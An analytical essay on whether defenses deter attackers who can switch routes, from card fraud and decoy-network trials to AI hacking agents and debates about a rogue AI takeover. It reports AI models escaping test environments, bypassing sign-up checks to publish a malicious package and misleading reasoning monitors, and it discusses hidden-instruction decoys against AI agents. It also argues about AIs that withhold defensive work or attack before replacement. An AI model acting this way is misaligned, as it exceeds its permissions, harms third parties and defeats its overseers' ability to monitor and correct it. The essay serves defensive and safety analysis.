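Online fraud now involves more cases and smaller losses per case than it did a decade ago. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2016, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Thieves took about the same amount of money from more than twice as many cards. One reason is that banks now often send customers a one-time code to approve a purchase, so a thief may have to trick the customer into revealing it. It's unclear how much work this adds, since criminals can automate some of it. Customers get nearly all of this money back, but many more of them have to deal with a canceled card.

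Banks also see many of these attempts. UK Finance estimates that banks stopped 70 percent, by value, of attempted fraud on cards, checks and online accounts in 2025, including £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud. Closing one route in shops therefore seems to have left thieves with another that banks can monitor fairly well.

### Scams in which the customer makes the payment

A criminal who can't get past a bank's checks can persuade the customer to send the money. The British payments industry calls this authorized push payment fraud. It includes fake investments, goods and romances, and cost customers £576.4 million in 2025, up from £420.7 million in 2020. UK Finance has no comparable figures from before 2020, so the records can't show how much scams grew when banks introduced chip and PIN.

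More recent figures show that the mix of scams has changed. Some scammers impersonate a bank or alter an invoice so that a payment meant for someone else goes to them. Banks can now warn customers when the name they enter doesn't match the account. The share of all scam losses that came from this type of scam fell from more than half in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the money goes where the customer intends, but the investment or romance is fake. Checking the recipient's name does little to stop these scams, and losses from them reached a record £437 million in 2025.

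Displaced scammers probably account for only a minority of the increase. Losses from redirected payments fell by roughly £80 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses from the other scams rose by nearly £240 million. Social media has made it easier to find victims for fake investments, and mandatory refunds may have encouraged more people to report scams. Some of the losses recorded in 2025 also came from scams that began years earlier.

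To the extent that criminals did move from card fraud to scams, victims were worse off. The average loss to an investment scam was about £14,900, more than a hundred times the average loss from a fraudulent remote purchase, and victims got back 48 percent of their money. Banks have more trouble detecting these scams because the customer approves the payment and often ignores warnings. Scammers may start by asking for small sums that don't look unusual. About two-thirds of scams begin online, where banks can't see them.

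However, the criminal usually has to do more work. A romance scam involves almost ten payments on average and can require weeks or months of conversation. But organized gangs can spread this work across many people, including trafficking victims whom they force to run scams from guarded compounds. The extra work therefore deters gangs less than it would deter someone working alone.

#### Comparing losses with spending

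Card fraud losses rose in cash terms from £504 million in 2004 to £595 million in 2025, but the ratios in the table imply that card spending nearly tripled, from about £360 billion to just over £1 trillion. If losses had stayed at their 2004 share of spending, they would have been almost £1.5 billion in 2025, about £880 million more than they were.

Displacement to other kinds of fraud can't easily account for the whole difference. UK Finance puts total fraud losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, including scams and fraud involving checks and online banking. Even if criminals would otherwise have taken all of that through cards, the total would equal about 0.12 percent of card spending, below the 0.141 percent lost to card fraud alone in 2004. This assumption overstates displacement, since scams and check fraud existed before chip and PIN.

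Chip and PIN doesn't account for the whole improvement, though. Banks also got better at spotting suspicious payments, and card fraud had already fallen as a share of spending before the chip arrived. Levi and Handley (2002) found that this share more than halved during the 1990s, to 0.145 percent. The decline had stalled by 2004, when the share was almost the same, but nobody knows whether it would have resumed without the chip.

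## Trials with human and AI hackers

Researchers can test how a defense affects attackers by building identical copies of a computer network, defending some of them and comparing how attackers do on each. Bank records don't allow such a comparison for the chip, since there is no record of what thieves would have done if it had never arrived.

### Professional testers and decoy machines

The Tularosa study is the largest such experiment with people. In it, 139 professional testers, whose job is to break into clients' networks to find weaknesses, each spent a day attacking a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

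Each tester got a separate copy of the network with 50 real computers. About half of the copies also had 50 decoys, which looked like real computers in a scan, but every attack on them failed. The researchers told about half of the testers that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did. The testers' task was to learn as much as they could about valuable targets without spoiling later operations.

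| Group | Testers | Successful attacks reported (average) | Detected attempts to use one well-known flaw on real computers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Testers who faced decoys reported about 70 percent fewer successful attacks than those who didn't, and sent a quarter less traffic to the real computers. Six of them stole valuable files, compared with 13 of the testers without decoys, although that difference falls just short of statistical significance.

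The decoys wasted a lot of the testers' effort. Of the commands that named a particular computer, 52 percent named a decoy. Half the computers were decoys, so this is about what random guessing would produce. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real computers for decoys.

Decoys also gave early warning. Every tester who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. On average, the first alert came after 21 minutes for testers who hadn't been told about deception and 12 minutes for those who had. Such alerts are rarely false alarms, because legitimate users have no reason to contact a decoy.

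The testers who faced decoys and had been warned about the deception made the least progress. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think many of them went looking for it. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Of the warned testers, 11 tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who hadn't been warned. The researchers saw no evidence that the warned testers were avoiding decoys, and took the lower number as another sign that they had made less progress. Their lost time was a form of virtual attrition, like the bombs that American aircraft couldn't carry because of North Vietnam's missiles. A later dissertation, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, reached a similar conclusion from the study's network traffic and found signs that the effect lasts.

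Bluffing about decoys might work too, but the evidence is weaker. Testers who were told about deception that didn't exist reported fewer successes than those who weren't told of any, and some blamed the imaginary decoys for their failures. None of the differences between these two groups was statistically significant.

The study probably makes decoys look too effective in some respects. The testers had one day, while more than half of them usually spend a week or longer on a job, so they had little time to work out which computers were fake. They also had nothing to lose by setting off alarms, and real intruders might be more cautious. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues made many comparisons and left out the ones that weren't significant, which makes it more likely that some reported effects are due to chance. But these decoys were crude, and commercial ones that let an attacker log in and look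 around may waste more of the attacker's time.

The testers also couldn't switch to another company, so the study measures what decoys do for the network that has them but can't detect displacement to other networks.

### Decoys for AI agents

Hackers now also use AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools that let them carry out long tasks on their own. An agent acts on the text it reads, which gives defenders a new way to mislead it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system whose decoys contain hidden instructions meant to derail an attacking agent. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, proposed a broader set of defenses that conceal real assets, plant false ones and set traps for such agents. However, developers increasingly train their models to resist hidden instructions, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out, so defenses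 that rely on these instructions may not work for long.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys that contained no hidden instructions. A small AI agent tried to steal records from a mock online service. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions with the service leaking its access key, 20 with the leak closed, and 20 with a fake key in place of the real one.

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent stole records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
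|---|---|---|
| Real key leaking | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in place of the leak | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak. The fake key added detection, because anyone who used it was almost certainly an intruder and the service could block them automatically. In a separate test with a decoy login page, the service was refusing the attacker's requests within about a third of a second, while a legitimate user made 100 requests without trouble.

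The position of the decoys mattered a great deal. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys elsewhere in the service. The agent took the real key, stole the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. There were only two such sessions, but the route-choice model predicts this result, since traps on other routes catch nobody until the defender closes the best route. The Tularosa testers kept running into decoys because they had to search the network for a way in.

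These results come from an agent much weaker than the leading ones. The service also had only one real weakness, so once Ghifiardi closed it, the agent had no other way in. A stronger agent attacking a real company might find another one, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

Decoys may also cause more false alarms as companies use AI agents for ordinary work. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had a valid key picked up the fake one, used it and was blocked. The service blocked suspects for only 15 minutes, which limits the damage from such mistakes.

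*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, offers some evidence on more capable models. It compares 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human testers and concludes that deception still works on AI, but for different reasons than on humans. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), the study behind the white paper found that agents keep acting on traps even after they say they have recognized them. An attacker might be able to fix this weakness fairly easily, though. *Say Shibboleth* mentions other research in which agents could skip any machine they suspected of being a decoy.

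*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* also describes a way to use decoys for channeling. An AI defender reads an application's source code and plans decoys in advance. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Even a successful attack then damages only the copy. This could protect a company that hasn't yet found or fixed a flaw, provided the attacker gives itself away before reaching anything valuable.

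### What an attack costs an AI

Decoys and hardening both make an attacker work harder. How much that is worth depends on what the work costs, and for the best AI models it has become very cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier test networks contained a weakness for the models to find, but this one had none that AISI knew of, and outside experts had reviewed its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

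| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As recently as April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

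At these prices, a defense that only makes an attack more work won't deter many attackers. Suppose a company's secrets are worth $100,000 to a thief. If a new defense made the attack ten times as much work, the cost would rise from $168 to about $1,680, which still leaves nearly all of the profit. The price is also falling. An attack with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 40 percent as much as one with GPT-6 Astra, so a defense that made the attack two and a half times as much work would only have canceled out one upgrade. Defenses that attackers avoid may still force them onto more expensive routes, but the extra cost matters much less when a machine does the work.

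Hardening can still help by making an attack fail. Zero Energy kept GPT-5.6 Sol out completely, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Some targets also withstood a newer model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of those rated "hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "elite". A defense like this loses its value abruptly once a model can beat it, so defenders can't assume that a target is safe because earlier models failed.

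An ordinary criminal couldn't simply buy this attack for $168, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a less restricted version only to approved security users and monitors how they use it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the $168 is closer to the cost of taking over a network from the inside than of breaking in from the internet. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users or cloud systems, which gave the models less to attack but also less to search.

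Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team, so the test didn't measure the value of human monitoring. A typical run lasted more than 15 hours, which could give defenders plenty of time to respond if they noticed the attack. In the Tularosa study, decoys would have alerted defenders within half an hour on average. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra would set off such alerts in a network like Zero Energy, or that a security team would react in time. But if defenders can remove an intruder and close the route it used, an attacker that fails loses its position in the network as well as a few hundred dollars.

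### Whether warning signs stop the models

The chance of a penalty can deter an attacker even when attempts take little effort. Human testers rarely face a penalty, but in 2026 several AI models accidentally went beyond their tests and attacked real organizations. These incidents offer some evidence about whether signs of danger make a model stop.

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents of its own on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth and published an assessment of all four in September. The same outside company had built all the tests. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without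 their normal cyber safeguards.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package in a public software repository. It needed an account there, and the sign-up checks held it up for more than 1,300 actions. The effort didn't deter it, and it kept trying until it found a way around the checks. Fifteen outside systems then installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

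Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to be from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

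Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When the model saw stronger evidence that the systems were real just before it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when the output included an explicit statement that the model had reached the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package, a small case of displacement.

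Direct instructions worked better, but their effect faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came last in its input, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. It went ahead much less often in replays with clues that the attack was unauthorized. An unreleased research model broke into several outside systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name. Stopping was partly luck, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point.

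The research model did much better when it had an acceptable way to quit. Its original target had shut down partway through the task, and it had gone looking for the target elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed this moment and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit within four turns every time. In the route-choice model, the instruction improved the research model's outside option, and it changed the research model's behavior far more than ambiguous warning signs did.

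These experiments mostly tested how the model responded to signs that it might harm other people or exceed its permission. They didn't test whether a model would stop because it expected defenders to catch it, shut it down or block its next attempt. None of the models tried to hide what it had done, so the incidents don't show how a model would behave if it wanted to avoid detection. Anthropic was also judging its own models, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

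Anthropic also checked whether its current monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught them. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Defenders who watch the remaining routes should therefore not rely on an attacker's own account of what it is doing.

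In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Newer models aren't always more restrained. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

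## Whether the argument holds against a rogue AI

The AI models that attacked real organizations in 2026 were trying to finish tasks that people had set them, whereas a rogue AI would pursue its own aims. Safety researchers most fear a takeover, in which an AI gains lasting control over humanity. Much of the debate about whether defenses could prevent one concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost all mental work) comes to see people as an obstacle to its factories and solar panels. It secretly infects nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

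Defenders could prepare for that particular attack, but the AI might then switch to another, and it would need to succeed only once.

### One open route could be enough

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) turns this worry into a "single domain theorem". If an attacker can beat the defenders in one domain, such as hacking, persuasion or biology, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then the defenses in all the other domains are useless. The theorem challenges the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which defenders stack several imperfect layers and count on one layer to stop whatever gets through the holes in another.

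The theorem is true almost by definition, so its relevance depends on whether any such domain exists. The post's example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again unless people obey. That route is short, but it spans more than one domain. Defenders could stop it by containing the AI, by training staff to refuse its requests, or by disconnecting such weapons from any computer that an AI could run on.

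Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, raised a different problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He thinks a superintelligence would probably have a better way to kill people than any plan people can come up with, so showing that particular plans would fail is little comfort. Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, calls such plans "superhuman strategies". People can't block a strategy in advance if they haven't thought of it, though they may still catch it under way. If they can't recognize it while it is under way, watching the remaining routes won't help.

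The force of Demski's point depends on how likely such a strategy is. Suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of taking over by the best known route, and defenders reduce its chance on every known route to 10 percent. Suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that it has found an unforeseen route that can't fail. The overall chance of a takeover then falls from 80 percent to 55 percent. The defenses cut the risk by 25 points instead of the 50 they would have cut if there were no hidden route, and they would be worthless only if a hidden route were certain.

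### Whether partial failure would deter an AI

*My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025) argues that the scenario gives the attacker miraculous technology while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Buterin points out that in the same scenario AI cures cancer and aging by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters in people's buildings.

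Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant alerts to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these measures would cut it 18-fold, so a disease whose carriers each infect 15 people would die out because each would then infect fewer than one. These figures are rough guesses. Sensors that can spot unfamiliar viruses in the environment would also make it hard to infect the whole world unnoticed. Buterin concedes that these measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones, but he doubts that drones could achieve such a sudden and complete victory.

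In computer security, he expects attackers to lead at first, while only they have the best tools for finding flaws. Eventually developers would use the same tools to remove flaws before releasing software. He admits that most security experts are less optimistic. Android's falling number of memory-safety flaws supports his view, but OpenAI's newest models still took over AISI's hardened test network.

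To counter superhuman persuasion, he proposes that people have AI assistants loyal to them, starting with politicians, officials and others who make important decisions. Kokotajlo objects that somebody would have to supply these assistants. In the *AI 2027* scenario, no company has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as the leading one.

Buterin thinks a war with an AI using biological weapons would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he doesn't claim they would win cleanly. But he argues they may not need to win, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose. If its attack would probably at least partly fail, it might prefer not to attack.

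Whether the argument holds against a rogue AI depends on what would happen to the AI after a failed attack. Suppose complete control is worth 100 to the AI and its present position is worth 60. If failure would leave it with nothing, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. But if the survivors would be too weak to do much against it, failure might leave it with 50, and it should then attack if its chance of success is above 20 percent.

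Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's measures could prevent a single knockout blow, but he thinks the survivors would be too weak to stop the AI from winning the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, he says, but it would also have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Air filters may therefore save many lives without deterring the attack. To deter it, people would also need some way to hurt the AI afterwards.

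Buterin lists three conditions for his defenses to succeed against a combined attack. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and it must not control public debate so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. The first depends partly on a political choice, since governments could buy all their security systems from one supplier or from many. Together the conditions mean that the defenses must not share a weakness. If a thousand cities ran the same software, a single flaw in it might let the AI disable all their defenses.

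### Whether strong defenses can make up for weak ones

Buterin had already responded to an argument like the single domain theorem in a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours. Rob Wiblin asked him about the computer scientist Wei Dai's argument that AI will speed up research in many directions, and that if even one of them favors attackers, that could be enough to cause human extinction. Buterin replied that strong defense in some domains can compensate for weak defense in others. For example, cannons made castles useless, but he thinks it is unclear whether they made warfare as a whole more favorable to attackers.

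The main objection is that secure computers don't stop a pathogen, and air filters don't stop a hacker. When cannons made castle walls less useful, defenders could rely on something else in the same war, such as a field army. Having other defenses doesn't help if one kind of attack can kill everyone by itself. Nuclear weapons also make it hard to argue that warfare has stayed balanced between attack and defense.

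Both sides are partly right, because some attacks require success in several domains. Suppose an AI that wants to release a pathogen has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a laboratory's computers, a 60 percent chance of finding someone to do the physical work, and a 70 percent chance that the pathogen spreads as planned. If it needs all three, its overall chance is 21 percent. If better computer security reduced the first figure to 10 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 4 percent, so in this case securing computers would greatly reduce the risk from a pathogen.

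But the AI might find another way past the step that has become harder. If it had a 40 percent chance of talking an employee into giving it access, its overall chance of success would still be about 17 percent, so the better security would have removed only a fifth of the risk. Strong defenses can therefore make up for weak ones only if they block something the attacker needs and can't easily get another way.

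In the interview, Buterin also said that fixing computer security would block every takeover scenario that depends on hacking. That is a good reason to fix it, although other routes to takeover would remain open. A defense would be even more valuable if it covered a step that all the routes share. For instance, every rogue AI needs computers to run on, so people could look for large computing jobs that nobody can account for. Carlsmith mentions this kind of monitoring, though he is more interested in watching AIs inside the companies that run them, where there are fewer variables to control.

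### When the attacker builds the defenses

Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, and that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough. But he doubts such a company would exist. He expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or drive them out of business, and he thinks making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. He fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the trustworthy one had missed or sabotage its countermeasures.

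Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress, replied that six months might not matter much, because an AI can't take over until it has a lot of physical infrastructure, which could take years to build. Davidson therefore sees more hope in a world where only one company has a trustworthy AI, and more reason to avoid combining all the companies' work into a single project.

If no company had a trustworthy AI, people would have to ask untrustworthy ones to design their defenses. Demski pointed out that these AIs could fail to produce the defenses that would block a takeover, or produce poor versions of them. This is worse than ordinary displacement, where attackers have to search for the weakest defense, because an AI that designs the defenses can choose which one will be weak.

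Davidson thought an AI that held back its best work would risk exposing itself. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence against the AI, and the company could train it to stop withholding ideas. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could enthusiastically run many defensive projects and neglect only those that would work against it. Some employees would be suspicious, but they couldn't convince everyone else. He compared them to members of the public who worry that OpenAI is gaining too much power but can't agree on whether its failure to adopt particular reforms is a bad sign.

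Lukas Finnveden, who has written about cooperation between people and AI, didn't think the comparison worked, because OpenAI can ignore a few nonprofits but would probably respond if the government and most of civil society demanded the same thing. A company whose whole staff wanted better defenses would have that kind of power over its AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would differ from the situation he had imagined, in which the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees didn't. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't put in as much effort as he had described.

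By the end they disagreed less about technology than about whether a company would act on suspicions it couldn't prove. Davidson's test also has a technical limit, because it can catch an AI only if the AI withholds ideas that human experts can think of themselves. It is therefore a reasonable check on an AI whose abilities are close to theirs, but a superintelligence could share everything on the experts' list and still withhold the one defense that mattered.

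### How a rogue AI differs from human attackers

Most of the evidence that defenses have value when attackers avoid them concerns human attackers, and a rogue AI would differ from them in several ways. The table gives a rough judgment of whether each difference makes an avoided defense worth more or less than it would be against an ordinary criminal. Here, a moderately capable AI is roughly as able as people overall and better at some tasks, such as hacking, but can't easily overpower them.

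| Condition | Moderately capable AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting motive | Worth less, if its aims outlast its task | Worth less, if its aims outlast its task |
| Cheap effort | Worth less, except where a longer route exposes it | Worth less, except for slow physical work |
| Knowledge of other routes | Worth somewhat less | Worth much less |
| Many tries | Worth more, if people notice failures and respond | Little effect, since it may need only one |
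| Penalty for failure | Worth more, unless it expects shutdown anyway | Little effect, if it is sure to win |
| Acceptable outside option | Worth more, if it believes the offer | Little effect, unless it wants very little |
| Irreversible success | Mixed, since many successes would be partial | More at stake, but no chance to learn afterwards |

#### Motive and effort

The Bogotá researchers suggested that a lasting motive makes offenders more likely to move, and terrorists who turned from hijacking to other hostage-taking seem to fit that pattern. Some AIs may not have such a motive. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes. Stealing computing power might help in principle, but the AI wouldn't have time to use it. Companies also want AIs for longer projects, such as helping a business grow over five years, and an AI with goals that long would have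 time to look for another route. The difference comes from the AI's goals rather than its intelligence, so a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be more likely to look for one.

Extra work does little to deter an AI that can take over a simulated company network for $168, unless the work is physical. Laboratories, factories and shipments take time however fast an AI can think, which is why Davidson expects a takeover to be slow. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that a rogue AI can break laws that a defender's AI has to obey. The rogue AI could pay people with stolen money, for example, while the defenders would have to raise theirs legally. But the defenders could work in the open and get help from the authorities.

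A defense that an AI avoids can also help by forcing the AI to take more actions, which can expose it even if it never gets tired or runs out of money. Suppose a company checks a random 5 percent of its AI's actions. If the AI can escape in three actions, the company has only a 14 percent chance of checking at least one of them. If better security forces the AI onto a route that takes 60 actions, the chance is 95 percent.

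However, a check is useful only if the person or program doing it can recognize a harmful action and respond in time. Carlsmith notes that an AI could take its harmful actions too quickly for anyone to react. A superintelligence might also make all 60 actions look harmless, so that even checking every one wouldn't help. Forcing an AI to take a longer route is therefore a much more reliable defense against a moderately capable AI than against a superintelligence.

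#### Knowledge of other routes

Many human offenders, like those in Jersey City, stick to places they know, and car thieves took years to discover the flaw in Hyundais. An AI has read about far more methods than any burglar, so even a moderately capable one would think of an alternative sooner. But it might lack the equipment and help needed to carry out that alternative.

There are also far fewer ways to take over the world than to burgle a house. In a discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one commenter hoped that an AI without overwhelming abilities would have only a few plausible routes to takeover, which people might then be able to block. If so, blocking each route is worth more.

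Carlsmith is also more hopeful about AIs near the human level, because people might be able to recognize all their strategies. He warns, though, that an AI could be ordinary in most respects and still brilliant at one kind of attack. He thinks people would need help from trustworthy AIs with superhuman abilities to reliably close off a superintelligence's routes. He would be very skeptical of any safety plan that depended on closing them off without that help.

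#### Penalties and repeated attempts

A company that catches an AI trying to escape could shut it down, retrain it or delete it. These are heavy penalties for an AI that would otherwise keep running, but no penalty for one that expects the company to delete it next week. Carlsmith opposes threatening AIs with anything worse, for moral and practical reasons, and prefers to make cooperation more attractive.

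Penalties also matter less as the chance of failure shrinks. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith explains that the usual argument for expecting a takeover assumes an AI that could succeed very easily in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and if it dislikes one method, it can choose another. Without that assumption, he argues, we have to look in detail at the AI's chances and alternatives. Hardening can therefore affect what an AI decides to do even if it doesn't close every route.

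Repeated attempts help defenders who notice the failed ones and respond. A rogue AI might make many small attempts, such as stealing passwords or copying itself to other computers, and each would give people a chance to find it and close the route it used.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could turn a central system for hunting rogue AIs against its owners. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. Kokotajlo has a point when an attacker can keep trying, because imperfect armor only delays such an attacker.

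A superintelligence might never make a failed attempt that people could learn from. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that it wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to stop it. On that view, humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* is less categorical, and argues that the outcome depends on what opposes the AI, including other AIs that might be able to compete with it.

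#### What the AI gets by not attacking

An AI with no acceptable alternative has little reason to be deterred by a small chance of success. Suppose that control of the world is worth 100 to it, and that both failure and doing nothing are worth 0. It should attack even if its chance of success is 3 percent. If people can offer it something worth 5, it should attack only if its chance is above 5 percent. Defenses that cut its chance from 8 percent to 3 percent would then prevent the attempt. A superintelligence with a 95 percent chance of winning would need an offer worth more than 95.

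Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offers of this kind to AIs that are secretly working against their developers but have at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A company would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its aims, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about. These reports could partly answer Demski's objection, because defenders might learn of routes they hadn't foreseen.

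The AI would have to believe the offer, but people might break the agreement once they had learned its secrets, and the AI couldn't take them to court. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that people can complete and verify soon, so the AI needn't rely on distant promises. A small offer could be enough if the AI wanted something modest, such as its own well-being. But the commenter who hoped that people could block the few routes to takeover doubted that such AIs would value peaceful alternatives at all, because their values might have almost nothing in common with ours.

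Other AIs might offer a rogue AI a better deal than people would. Finnveden worries that several untrustworthy superintelligences would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson doesn't see why they would deal only with one another, since any of them could expose the rest in exchange for a reward from people. He adds that people can use courts and contracts, while AIs plotting to break the law would have trouble trusting each other. Finnveden still thinks there is less than a 50 percent chance that people would make a good enough offer, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

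#### An AI that can't afford to wait

An AI that expects its developer to replace it might attack before it is ready. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argues that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. *Can the AI afford to wait?* adds that further training could change the AI's goals, which the AI might consider as bad as deletion.

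Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over now. In a year it would have an 80 percent chance if it were still in use with the same goals, but there is only a 5 percent chance that it will be. Waiting therefore gives it a 4 percent chance overall, so it does better by attacking now. The attack would probably fail, and people would learn that their AI was dangerous.

Now suppose better defenses cut the AI's chance of succeeding with an immediate attack to 2 percent. It would then do better to wait, and the risk from this AI falls from 10 percent to 4. In most cases, though, the company would replace it without learning what it had planned. The defenses would also have prevented a failed attack that might have led people to treat its successors more carefully. An amnesty or reward for AIs that admit their aims could warn people without an attack.

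The prospect of replacement might not force an AI to hurry if it can pass on its goals to its successor. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes a model that helps design its successor and secretly preserves its own objectives in it. Redwood Research doubts that an early AI could do this easily, since it would have to do secretly what its developers had failed to do openly. Real AIs may also be less calculating than the example assumes, so some might attack too early and others wait too long.

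#### When one success is final

Residents can fit better locks after a burglary, but people couldn't correct their defenses after an AI takeover. Slowing an attacker down is worth much less if the attacker's first success ends the contest, as the German crossing at Sedan nearly did for France. But the stakes are so high that even a small reduction in the chance of a takeover could be worth a great deal. A moderately capable AI is more likely to achieve something that people can still reverse, such as escaping to a rented server.

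Even a small risk adds up if it continues. With a 5 percent chance of a takeover each year, the chance over 20 years is 64 percent. Defenses that cut the yearly risk to 1 percent would reduce that to 18 percent, but the total would keep rising for as long as the danger lasted. The defenses would mainly give people more time. Buterin thinks this is valuable, since people would be better prepared for a superintelligence that arrives in ten years than for one that arrives in three. Carlsmith would use the time to have weaker AIs that people can still control do safety research, so that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, it would behave well even if it had a way to take over.
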